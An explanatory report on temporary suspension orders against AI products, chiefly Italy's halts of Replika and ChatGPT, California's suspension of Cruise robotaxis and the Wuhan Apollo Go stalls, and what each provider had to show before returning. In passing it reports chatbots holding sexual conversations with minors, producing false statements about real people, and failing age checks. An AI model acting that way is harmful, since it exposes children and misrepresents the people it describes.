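# Temporary suspension orders against unsafe AI features, and the conditions for lifting them

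## What a temporary suspension order is and where the power comes from

A temporary suspension order is a binding instruction from a public authority to a company to stop offering a product or feature, or to stop using data in a particular way, until the company meets certain conditions. Since 2023, authorities in Europe, Asia and the Americas have issued such orders against artificial intelligence (AI) products already in use, including the chatbots Replika, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok and a fleet of driverless taxis in California. Several of these products came back, some within weeks.

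A provider is the company that offers an AI product. A feature is one capability of a product that the provider can switch off separately, such as image editing in a chatbot. Reinstatement is the return of a product or feature with the authority's consent. It sets these orders apart from most other regulation because the authority has to decide what would make the product acceptable again, whereas a permanent ban only requires it to decide that the product is unacceptable.

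### The parts of an order

A temporary suspension order has seven parts: a trigger, a legal basis, a scope, a duration, a lifting condition, verification, and monitoring after the feature returns. Any parts that authorities leave vague tend to cause problems later.

The trigger is the event or finding that leads the authority to act, such as an injury, a run of complaints or a newspaper investigation. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the European Union's general law on policing products already on sale, requires authorities to consider complaints and media reports when they choose what to check. An interim measure is an order that an authority makes before its investigation ends, to prevent harm in the meantime. Because the authority may turn out to be wrong, the regulation requires it to state the exact grounds of any order and normally to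 give the company at least ten working days to put its case before the order is made. In an urgent case the authority can act at once, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order.

The legal basis is the statute that gives the authority its power, and the scope is what the order suspends, for which users and in which territory.

A suspension can last for a fixed period or until a condition is met. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, a court can cut off access to a service for four weeks and, according to the text in Prighter's *Article 51*, can let the national regulator extend the block by further periods of the same length, up to a maximum number. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets no fixed period. It lets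 an authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing", where processing means almost anything a company does with personal data. The regulator must act to keep a four-week block from lapsing, whereas an open-ended limitation stays until the provider gives the authority a reason to lift it.

The lifting condition is what the provider must do or show before the order ends. If an authority finds children using a chatbot meant for adults, for example, it can tell the provider either to add an age check or to show that children no longer get in. The provider could meet the first condition with just a form that asks for a date of birth. To meet the second, it would need to have people try to get past the check and count how many succeed.

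Verification means that someone other than the provider's spokespeople checks whether the provider has met the condition in practice. The 2019 regulation requires authorities to have procedures for verifying that companies have taken the corrective action they were supposed to take. It also lets authorities demand technical documents and access to embedded software, inspect premises unannounced, and buy samples under a cover identity to take them apart.

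These are mostly tools for physical goods. An inspector who buys a toaster can assume that the next one off the line has the same wiring. But a chatbot runs on the provider's own computers, and the provider can change it overnight. Users also keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that the system's safeguards fail. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that a feature will still be safe a month later. This makes monitoring after a feature returns more important for AI than for most products, and somebody needs the power to stop the feature again.

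### Measures that look similar

A fine punishes past conduct and leaves the product running. Under the GDPR an authority can impose one "in addition to, or instead of" a halt to processing, so a provider may face both. The fine, capped at 4 percent of worldwide turnover, is the better-known threat. But IAPP's *Cease processing orders under the GDPR*, an account of a talk by Helen Dixon, then Ireland's data protection commissioner, argues that an order to stop may affect a company just as much, or more. This is plausible for a chatbot, because a large company can pay a fine from the revenue of a product that still runs, whereas a halt cuts off that revenue and sends users to a rival.

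Unlike a suspension, a final ban has no condition for lifting it. In practice, a suspension can become a ban without anyone having decided on one, because the provider may be unable to meet the condition or may not think a small market worth the trouble.

The concept of a recall comes from the regulation of goods. In the 2019 regulation, a recall means getting a product back from the people who have it, and a withdrawal means keeping a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. Neither fits software on a distant server very well, so the EU AI Act's definition of a recall (in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*) also covers "disabling the use" of an AI system. This kind of recall and a suspension can look identical to a user when they take effect, but a recall has no built-in process for returning the system to use.

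A regulator can also take the milder step of ordering a company to repair a fault while the service runs. A data protection authority, for example, can order a company to bring its processing into line with the law in a specified manner and by a specified date. For ordinary products, authorities in the EU normally start with an order to repair and move to a prohibition if the company fails to act or the risk persists. The AI Act follows the same sequence, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 79*. Repair in service lets people keep a useful product while a fixable fault is corrected, but users carry the risk until the provider finishes. That risk is tolerable for a badly worded privacy notice and much less so for a car that fails to stop.

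A provider can also suspend a feature voluntarily. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would cut off teenagers worldwide from its AI characters, which are chatbots with distinct personalities. It made the announcement in an update to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, a post by two of its executives (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). The pause covered anyone who had given a teenage birthday and anyone whom Meta's age-prediction software classified as a teenager. Adults kept access to the characters, according to *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026). Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant.

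Meta announced the pause as its own decision, though it was plainly under pressure from authorities. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) recounted reports of sexual conversations between the characters and minors, investigations by the Federal Trade Commission (the American consumer protection agency) and the Texas attorney general, and a trial in New Mexico due to start within weeks. The pause was to last "until the updated experience is ready", and Meta would judge when that was. A further update to Mosseri and Wang's post in April 2026 dealt with movie ratings and did not announce a return.

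A voluntary pause can go further than an order, because few regulators could switch off a feature for teenagers in every country at once. But nobody outside Meta has set conditions for bringing the characters back or has to approve the decision.

### Four things an authority can stop

An authority can stop a whole service in one country, a single feature, the processing of personal data, or an activity that needs an operating permit. An invented case shows how much the effects depend on which of these the authority stops.

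Suppose a million people in one country use a chatbot, and fifty thousand of them use a feature that reads a photograph of a medicine packet and suggests a dose. The provider also runs forty dispensing kiosks in pharmacies under a health ministry permit, and the same software sets the doses there. The software turns out to suggest adult doses for small children.

If a regulator has internet companies block the whole service, a million people lose the chatbot, including 950,000 who have never used the faulty feature. Some users will get around the block by routing their connection through another country. The kiosks will keep handing out the wrong doses because they do not depend on the public website or app.

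If the regulator orders the provider to switch off the feature wherever it runs, fifty thousand people and forty kiosks lose it, and other users are unaffected. This order fits the harm most closely, provided that the feature can be separated from the rest of the system. Otherwise, a parent who can no longer upload a photograph may type the name of the medicine into the ordinary chat window and get the same bad answer.

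An order against processing personal data can be broad or narrow. A chatbot cannot answer without processing what people type, so a broad order closes the service to the whole country, much as a block does, except that the provider has to carry it out. A narrow order might only forbid the provider from using the conversations to train its next model. Users would notice no change, and the chatbot would still give wrong doses for children.

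Suspending the permit shuts the forty kiosks. The million users of the chatbot keep everything, including the fault.

Each authority can order only the suspensions its own statute allows. A data protection authority has no power over pharmacy kiosks, and a health ministry may have no power to block a website. The scope of an order and the conditions for lifting it therefore tend to depend on which authority acts first.

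### Where the power comes from

The powers fall into five main groups. The first comes from data protection law, which concerns people's control over information about themselves. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can order a halt itself, subject to safeguards that include an effective remedy in court. Italy's authority relied on this power against Replika and ChatGPT in 2023.

Online safety law deals with harmful or illegal content, and in Europe regulators usually need a court order to cut off a service. In Britain, the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, ask a court for an interim order against firms that supply a service with things it needs, such as payments or advertising. Ofcom can seek to block access only if that lesser step has not prevented significant harm, or would not, though interim blocking orders also exist. Under the EU's Digital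 Services Act, the national regulator first requires the company's management to submit an action plan. It can ask a court for a block only if the infringement continues, causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens life or safety, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in the Act's stricter tier, which covers services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the EU gave it four months to comply, The Straits Times reported in *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

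Permit law applies where a business needs permission to operate, as driverless taxi companies do in California. The agency that granted the permit can suspend it, and the operator then has to show that the permit should be reinstated.

Product safety law allows authorities to restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall goods that endanger people, and the AI Act extends this approach to AI systems. Under the 2019 regulation, an authority can also set conditions that must be met before a product goes on the market, but only where the risk arises in certain circumstances or for certain users. These are similar to conditions for lifting a suspension, though the regulation doesn't call them that.

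Export control is the least obvious of the five. A government can require a company to hold a licence before it supplies a sensitive technology to foreigners, generally for national security reasons. The requirement depends on who the customers are and where they live, not on whether the product has harmed any of them.

American states are also trying to use consumer protection law and the courts. On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026), Uthmeier wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT, limit its human-like features and stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party while the lawsuit proceeds. If the court agrees, OpenAI might have to change ChatGPT in Florida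 or stop offering parts of it there. The request for third-party approval is notable because OpenAI could not satisfy it with its own assurances alone.

Competition authorities also use interim measures. Meta barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp in October 2025 and later let them back for a fee. The European Commission then gave Meta five working days to restore free access (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). This order keeps a service open to protect competitors, rather than closing one to protect the public as a suspension does. It can last up to three years while the investigation continues (MLex, *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*), and Meta said it would appeal (Engadget, *EU orders Meta to stop blocking rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp*).

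A provider that wants its product back will therefore face different demands depending on which authority suspended it. A data protection authority can ask about notices, consent and the handling of data. A permit agency can ask whether the operation is safe, and an export-control office can ask who the customers are. None of them has to ask about the fault that alarmed the public. In the case of the medicine packets, somebody ought to establish that the software no longer suggests adult doses for children. An inspector could test it with a stack of packets and a list of correct doses, or the company could give its word. It is also possible that nobody would check, because the order was about data. This leaves open who must prove what, and to whom, before the feature returns.

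## Replika and ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, stopped Replika, a chatbot app that plays the part of a friend or lover, on 2 February 2023 and ChatGPT on 30 March. It used the same GDPR article and emergency procedure both times. It later suspended each order on conditions, and eventually fined both providers. A court in Rome annulled the fine against OpenAI, ChatGPT's provider, in March 2026.

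### The power to stop processing

Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets a data protection authority limit or ban processing, while the milder point (d) lets it order repairs by a set date. The Italian authority used (f) to stop the chatbots and (d) to set the conditions for their return. A condition set under (d) stays binding after the product is back, so a company that neglects it risks a fine, though not automatically a second halt. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) used (f) to impose a "definitive" limit, instead of a temporary one, on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

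The authority normally decides through a panel of four members. The Replika order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), quotes the authority's internal rules, which let the president act alone when a case is too urgent to convene the panel in time. The panel must then meet within thirty days, and if it does not ratify the president's order, the order loses its effect from the day it was made. The company gets no hearing before the halt. Luka, which makes Replika, and OpenAI each had twenty days afterwards to explain themselves, and they would have faced criminal penalties as well as a fine if they had defied the orders.

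Formally, each order covered only the personal data of people in Italy, but both companies complied by cutting off access from the country altogether.

### Replika

Luka, a company in San Francisco, advertised Replika as a chatbot that could improve people's mood, calm their anxiety and help them look for love. Users could set it up as a friend, a romantic partner or a mentor. Journalists tried the app and reported that it put children and emotionally fragile people at risk. The authority then looked at the sign-up process and found that Luka asked only for a name, an email address and a gender. The app did not block users even when they said they were minors. The two main app stores rated Replika for people over 17, but its terms of service barred only children under 13 and required a parent's permission up to 18.

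Data protection law requires a company to have a legal basis for processing personal data, such as consent or a contract with the user. Luka's privacy policy did not make clear which basis it relied on. A contract could not be the basis for children's data, because under Italian law minors cannot conclude contracts for services that involve handing over so much personal data. The authority concluded that Luka was processing children's data unlawfully. Since Luka had no way to tell children from adults, the authority extended the limit to every user in Italy.

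Luka asked the authority to lift the order on 31 March and again on 26 April. After a hearing in May it offered to end sexual conversations for users in Italy and to put romantic ones behind a paywall, where a payment card would serve as a further check on age. On 22 June the authority suspended its order on six conditions. Luka had to do four things by 28 July:

- show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they signed up;
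- put an age gate, a page that asks for a date of birth, on every registration page;
- add a "cooling-off period", so that a child whom the gate had turned away could not simply enter another date;
- give users an easy way to see, correct or delete their data, or to object to its use.

Fifteen days before reopening, the company also had to submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly by analysing their language, and a plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies. The flagging plan was the only condition that did much to protect emotionally fragile adults, although the authority had identified them as at risk in February.

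Luka replied on 14 July that it had complied with all six measures. But it said it would apply each one in Italy once the service resumed there, so the authority had a description of the safeguards but could not test them on an Italian service.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that ended the case, reported the results of the authority's own technical checks of these safeguards, 21 months after Luka's letter. The cooling-off period lasted 24 hours, but it failed if the user browsed in incognito mode. A child whom the age gate had rejected could finish signing up by entering a new email address, even one that did not exist. A child who had lied about their age could later correct the date of birth in their profile and keep using the app. The language analysis worked only when users said unmistakably that they were minors, and the app then merely asked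 them to confirm that they were adults. Users could press a button to flag replies, but the authority could not tell what happened after that.

These checks require only a browser and some time. If the authority had made them a condition of Replika's return, Luka would have had to show that children could not access Replika, instead of only reporting that it had installed an age gate.

Even so, the authority did not stop Replika a second time. It gave Luka thirty days to fix the age checks and the privacy policy, which was still available only in English. It also fined Luka for the state of the service on 2 February 2023. The published decision omits the amount while Luka's appeal is pending, but EDPB's *AI*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, puts it at 5 million euros. The authority kept open a separate inquiry into the legal basis for the whole life cycle of Replika's model,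 including its training. Luka had argued that the case belonged to the Dutch authority because it had staff in the Netherlands. It never named a Dutch company or produced a document proving that one existed, and the Italian authority dismissed the argument. OpenAI later made a similar argument with much stronger documentation.

### The order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. OpenAI later told the authority that it had notified 440 people in Italy. Ten days after the leak the authority's president signed the order, and the panel ratified it on 8 April. The same president had used the same procedure against Replika in February, although the newspaper Il Foglio (2023) described the ChatGPT decision as the first of its kind.

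The leak prompted the inquiry, but the order was based on four other grounds. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the later decision on the fine, sets them out again.

The authority objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about what it did with their data. This applied to users, and even more to the many people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data OpenAI had collected from the internet to train its models. The authority also found no legal basis for this training. It objected that ChatGPT sometimes produced false statements about real people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Finally, OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, but the company did not check users' ages, and children could receive answers unsuited to their age.

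OpenAI blocked users in Italy and, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, immediately confirmed that it was willing to cooperate. The company met the panel by video on 5 April, and over the next two days it asked the authority in writing to lift the order.

### The nine conditions

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet before ChatGPT could return. The right-hand column gives OpenAI's own account, from letters it sent between April and September.

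| What OpenAI had to do | Deadline | Needed before the return? | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice telling users and non-users how it uses their data for training | 30 April | Yes | It had published a privacy policy and help pages on training |
| 2. Let people in Italy, users or not, object to the use of data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Yes | It had added an online form for people in Europe |
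| 3. Let people have false statements about them corrected or, if that is technically impossible, have their data erased | 30 April | Yes | It was still researching correction and took requests by email or form |
| 4. Link to the notice where people can read it before signing up, and show it to existing users when they return | 30 April | Yes | It had put links on the home, login and sign-up pages and prepared a pop-up window for existing users |
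| 5. Stop citing the contract with users as the basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Yes | It had chosen legitimate interest |
| 6. If it chose legitimate interest, give users an easy way to object | 30 April | Yes | It had provided an opt-out form |
| 7. Ask all users in Italy for their age and turn away minors | 30 April | Yes | It refused under-13s and let in 13- to 17-year-olds who said a parent had agreed |
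| 8. Submit a plan for real age verification, then carry it out | 31 May for the plan, 30 September for its start | No | It proposed several methods in May and chose an outside company in September |
| 9. Run an information campaign on radio, television, the internet and in newspapers, with content agreed with the authority | 15 May | No | It had given a newspaper interview, bought newspaper space and put up a web page |

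The fifth condition refers to legitimate interest, a legal basis that lets a company process data without people's consent, provided that its interest outweighs their rights. This basis suits a company that has already collected data from much of the internet, because asking everyone for consent afterwards would be impractical. The authority let OpenAI choose between consent and legitimate interest, and OpenAI chose legitimate interest.

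Two of OpenAI's measures did not fully meet the conditions as written. The third condition required a tool for people to have their data corrected or erased, but OpenAI offered only a place to send requests while it looked for a way to correct the model. The seventh required an age gate that excluded minors, but OpenAI's excluded only children under 13, and a 15-year-old needed only to confirm a parent's consent. ChatGPT still returned at the end of April, four weeks after the suspension.

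OpenAI said it had fixed the bug behind the 20 March leak within a day, and none of the authority's nine conditions for ChatGPT's return dealt with the leak or required proof of the fix. The authority also did not ask how often ChatGPT made false statements about people, or set an acceptable rate.

### What the authority checked and what it took on trust

In its April decision, the authority suspended its order "as from compliance" with the first seven points and asked OpenAI to report by 30 April what it had done. The decision did not provide for an inspection, or for a further decision confirming that OpenAI had complied, before the service reopened. The authority reserved the right to step in again if OpenAI carried out the measures badly.

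OpenAI reported on 28 April. Anyone could confirm parts of the letter by checking the website for a link or an age gate, but outsiders could not check other parts, such as whether OpenAI left people's data out of the next training run after they filled in the objection form. When the authority asked in October how correction and erasure worked in practice, OpenAI replied with a description of its procedures and some screenshots of ChatGPT refusing requests for private information.

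The authority's own investigation dealt mainly with the period before the halt. It found that the March 2023 privacy policy was only in English and that OpenAI had not placed the link where people would see it before entering their details. OpenAI produced a risk assessment, first drafted in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch, and an undated assessment of its legitimate interest. The authority charged that neither document proved OpenAI had chosen a legal basis before it started.

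The two conditions due after ChatGPT's return had different outcomes. For age verification, OpenAI hired a specialist company, Yoti. One of Yoti's methods estimates age from a selfie with an error that OpenAI put at 1.79 years, which is enough for some 12-year-olds to pass as 13. After a short trial, OpenAI settled on three options: the selfie, a scan of an identity document, and a small temporary charge to a credit card. Yoti would send OpenAI only the result. This was a real improvement on asking for a date of birth, and OpenAI made it five months after ChatGPT returned. OpenAI also gave the authority its contract with Yoti and Yoti's certifications, but these do not show how many children in Italy still got past the checks.

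On 15 May, the deadline for the information campaign, OpenAI announced that it had already run newspaper material and an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The authority had not agreed the content and expressed "strong opposition". OpenAI then offered television and radio messages, but in June the authority found the plans below its expectations and refused to lend its logo. ChatGPT had by then been back for almost two months. The authority let the service continue and included the breach in the fine.

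### The fine and the Rome judgment

On 20 December 2024, the authority announced the fine of 15 million euros and an order to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media. According to the judgment that later annulled the fine, Tribunale di Roma (2026), the authority had found that OpenAI failed to notify it of the March leak, could not show a legal basis for training, informed people poorly, lacked age checks and did not run an earlier campaign as ordered. This list does not include accuracy, one of the four grounds for the halt. The authority had sent Ireland the files on breaches it regarded as ongoing and kept those it regarded as finished.

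That division decided the case. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with a base in the EU deals with a single lead authority, the one in the country where it has that base. OpenAI had set up an Irish company on 24 March 2023, six days before the order, and Ireland's authority formally recognised it as OpenAI's European base on 15 February 2024. By then the Italian authority had opened a case to fine OpenAI but had not decided it.

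The Italian authority argued that the rule did not apply to breaches that had ended before that date. The judge, Damiana Colla, disagreed. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if no final decision has been made. The opinion concerns "mainly" continuing breaches, and she took that word to mean that it could also cover finished ones. She also saw a practical problem with the Italian position, since a court would have to examine the nature of each breach before deciding which authority had the power to examine it.

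On 18 March 2026 she annulled the whole decision, including the media campaign, without considering OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal. The court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out in an analysis reported in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The authority had already removed the decision from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). OpenAI had not needed to pay during the appeal, because the court had suspended the fine in March 2025 in return for a bank guarantee for the full amount.

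The judgment does not affect the 2023 suspension of ChatGPT. OpenAI had challenged only the decision of November 2024, and in March 2023 it had no recognised base in the EU, so each national authority could act on its own territory. But the Italian authority could not easily repeat the order today. If a company's lead authority were in another EU country, the Italian authority would have to use the urgency exception in Article 66 of the GDPR, which limits national measures to three months. ChatGPT's four-week suspension would have fitted within that limit, but Replika's would have exceeded it, since it ran from February to late June before the authority set its conditions.

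### What the halt cost, and whether it was proportionate

Italy lost access to ChatGPT overnight while neighbouring countries kept it, so economists could treat the halt as a natural experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared changes in Italy with those in other European countries over the same days. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

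The study also examined how people got around the block, using Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides a user's location. It compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries that had behaved like it before the halt. Interest in tools for bypassing the block rose significantly in Italy, which helps explain the quick recovery. It also shows a weakness in the protection, since a teenager who appears to be connecting from France does not encounter an age check built for Italy.

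*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists covering more than 36,000 GitHub users, found no uniform fall like the halving reported in the first paper. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been losing time to bad suggestions. Whatever the reason, the average harm to programmers' productivity from the halt looks smaller and less certain than the first paper implied.

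In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), Jeremy Bertomeu and three co-authors ranked Italian companies by how exposed their work was to tools like ChatGPT. During the halt, shares in the more exposed companies returned about 9 percent less than those in less exposed ones. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened for some companies, a sign that investors found it harder to digest information. The 9 percent difference is large for the loss of one chatbot for a month, particularly since companies could still use other AI tools. Other news in those weeks may account for part of it.

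These studies measure what users and investors lost. Nobody has produced a comparable estimate of how much the halt benefited children or the people whose data OpenAI had collected, so the studies cannot show whether the order did more good than harm.

Critics objected to the order at the time. Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called it disproportionate and said that privacy problems affect almost every online service. A contributor to an Italian mailing list, Antonio (2023), complained that the authority had not explained why the matter was too urgent for the full panel. OpenAI later said that it had received no complaints or requests from users between the launch and the halt. In response to the general criticism, the authority said that it did not want to hold back AI and that the law applied to OpenAI as to anyone else. It also rejected the defence that Europe had no agreed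 standard for checking ages, saying that a company must still make a reasonable effort with the technology available.

The critics have a good point about which power the authority chose to use. On 11 April it issued a list of required changes with deadlines under point (d). It could have issued much the same list on 30 March and left ChatGPT running. Most of the faults had existed since November 2022, and another month of an incomplete privacy notice would have done little harm. The case for urgency was stronger for children, as it had been with Replika, but the age gate that allowed ChatGPT to return relied on children to give their real age.

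The suspension got results quickly. OpenAI confirmed at its hearing that before the authority intervened, people who did not use ChatGPT could not opt out of training. They had an opt-out form 17 days after the authority set its conditions. OpenAI was allowed to leave the media campaign until after ChatGPT's return, and the campaign was still in dispute when the authority imposed its fine a year and a half later.

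## Robotaxis in California in 2023 and in Wuhan in 2026

ChatGPT returned to Italy after OpenAI sent the data protection authority a letter describing the steps it had taken. A robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver, should be harder to bring back because its operator must first regain its permit.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost its driverless permits in California in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. It never got them back. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped running in Wuhan after more than 100 of its cars stalled in traffic on 31 March 2026. By August people in parts of the city could book rides again, although neither Baidu nor the authorities had explained what went wrong.

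### The crash and the missing footage

At about 9.30 pm on 2 October 2023, an unidentified vehicle hit a pedestrian on a crossing in central San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour before it finally stopped. This account comes from the *Order of Suspension* (2023) by the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for self-driving cars.

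Cruise's car tried to clear the lane because it had misread the crash as a side impact, according to the engineering consultants who later examined it for the company. Pulling over is normally a safeguard, since a car that stays in its lane after a collision may cause another one.

Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw at the meeting ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the rest of the footage, received it on 13 October and suspended the permits on 24 October. Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers during those eleven days, a long time if the danger was serious enough to justify an immediate suspension.

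### Two orders with four grounds

Cruise held a deployment permit for its commercial service, a permit for testing cars with nobody inside, and a permit for testing with a safety driver at the wheel, ready to take over. The DMV suspended the deployment and driverless testing permits in separate orders (California DMV, 2023). Each order cited both the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose information as grounds.

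| Permit suspended | Rule in the state regulations | Ground | What the DMV relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 228.20(b)(6) | The vehicles' performance shows that they are not safe for public operation | The car moved off with a pedestrian underneath |
| Deployment | 228.20(b)(3) | The manufacturer has misrepresented safety information about its technology | Cruise did not disclose the second movement on 3 October |
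| Driverless testing | 227.42(c) | The manufacturer is doing something that requires immediate suspension for people's safety on the road | The test cars might respond to a crash in the same way |
| Driverless testing | 227.42(b)(5) | An act or omission by the manufacturer makes its testing an unreasonable risk to the public | Cruise did not disclose the second movement on 3 October |

Under the California Code of Regulations, the department "may" suspend a deployment permit immediately if one of the listed grounds applies. It normally has to give 15 days' written notice before suspending a testing permit, but must ("shall") suspend it immediately if people's safety on the road requires it (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.42*). Cruise had five days to request a hearing on the deployment permit, and the department then had to hold it within 21 days. For the testing permit, Cruise had 60 days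 to request a hearing. Neither request would have put the cars back on the road in the meantime.

The crash involved a car from the commercial service, so the DMV had to explain why it was also stopping the test cars. It reasoned that the car's behaviour raised doubts about the test cars too, and that they posed an unreasonable risk until the DMV could judge whether they were safe. This inference is sound for cars that share the same software, because if one makes a bad decision after a crash, the others are likely to make the same one. A human taxi driver's bad decision is weaker evidence about the company's other drivers.

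The grounds about withheld information matter because the DMV cannot attend every crash and relies on the company's recordings. If Cruise had volunteered the full video, two of the DMV's four grounds would have had no factual basis. The DMV could still have suspended both permits for the car's behaviour, but it is uncertain whether it would have. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had only asked the company to halve its fleet.

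### What Cruise had to prove

Each order was to last until Cruise had "demonstrated to the department" that it had taken appropriate action to correct the deficiencies behind the suspension. The California DMV said in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that there was no set time for a suspension. It had told Cruise what steps to take to apply for reinstatement, but did not list them in the statement. It would not approve an application until Cruise had met the requirements "to the department's satisfaction". The reinstatement form enclosed with the order has spaces for a name, a signature and a date, and does not require evidence.

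This lifting condition is stricter than the Italian ones because the company must prove its case to the agency that stopped it before it can return. It is also vaguer, because OpenAI could check its progress against a list of nine measures, while Cruise had to satisfy officials who had not publicly committed to any particular standard.

Cruise could test for the fault in the car's behaviour by putting a dummy under a car on a closed track, staging various kinds of collision and counting how often the car moved off. The failure to disclose is harder to test for, because a company that wants its permits back will take care to be open. The department could have asked for direct access to crash recordings, or for every recording within a fixed number of hours, so that it did not have to rely on what Cruise chose to show at a meeting.

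The DMV did not suspend Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver. A person at the wheel could have kept the car still after it first stopped, so this permit let Cruise collect evidence for reinstatement without exposing the public to the same risk. It also created a natural route for a staged return, with limited uses first and monitoring between stages. Chatbots have no close equivalent to a safety driver, because nobody can sit beside each user and stop a bad reply.

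### Cruise after the suspension

California ordered Cruise's driverless cars off its roads, as Reuters' *California sidelines GM Cruise’s driverless cars, cites safety risk* reported. ITS International's *Cruise 'pauses' driverless operations in San Francisco* (2023) reported Cruise's announcement that it was "pausing" operations there, but the state's order already required it to stop. Two days after the order, Cruise also stopped its driverless cars in other states, where the California DMV had no power.

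The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates companies that carry paying passengers, also suspended Cruise's authority to offer driverless rides. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu said the city had asked the commission to set safety requirements before letting robotaxis expand there, and he again called on it to reverse the expansion. The commission then opened a case against Cruise for withholding the same information about the crash and settled it in June 2024 for $112,500.

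In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars for a software update meant to keep them stationary after a similar crash. Cruise had this fix for the driving fault about five weeks after the original crash, but its driverless permits remained suspended for more than a year. Either the DMV wanted more than the update or Cruise was not ready to ask for its permits back.

Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to find out why regulators had not learned about the dragging. The firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about it before the meetings on 3 October. They had planned to show officials the video without explaining it. A poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. The lawyers found no plan to deceive regulators, but they described poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude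 towards officials. Cruise paid for the report, so it is weaker evidence than a DMV inspection would have been, although it did criticise the company.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, for filing incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a further $500,000.

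By then Cruise had begun a limited return. It sent out cars with human drivers in Phoenix in the spring of 2024, then in Dallas and Houston, and in September announced that it would go back to the San Francisco area with a few supervised cars. On 10 December GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

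The DMV never banned Cruise permanently, but the suspension had the same result. The order was not the only cause, because GM had other reasons to leave an expensive business. Still, Cruise earned nothing from driverless rides for over a year while its main rival, Waymo, kept its permits and continued to expand. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith had predicted in TechHQ's *DMV drives Cruise off California’s roads* that "the whole industry will suffer", which turned out to be too pessimistic about Waymo.

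### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

Apollo Go cars began stopping on main roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan at 8.57 pm on 31 March 2026, according to a police report quoted by TechNode (2026). Some stopped in fast lanes. Police said that nobody was hurt and that the preliminary cause was a system failure. Reuters reported that a traffic officer said in a video from the Shanghai news outlet The Paper that 100 or more cars had stopped.

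Some passengers waited on the roads for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, *“萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放*). The doors opened, but getting out on an elevated expressway is not clearly safer than staying in the car. One passenger reported seeing a message that promised help in five minutes, waiting ten, and then reaching customer service through the emergency button (FintecDaily, 2026, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*). Another said that the system had cut off every emergency call and that the company's helpline answered only after more than twenty attempts (凤凰网 [Phoenix news site], 2026, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*).

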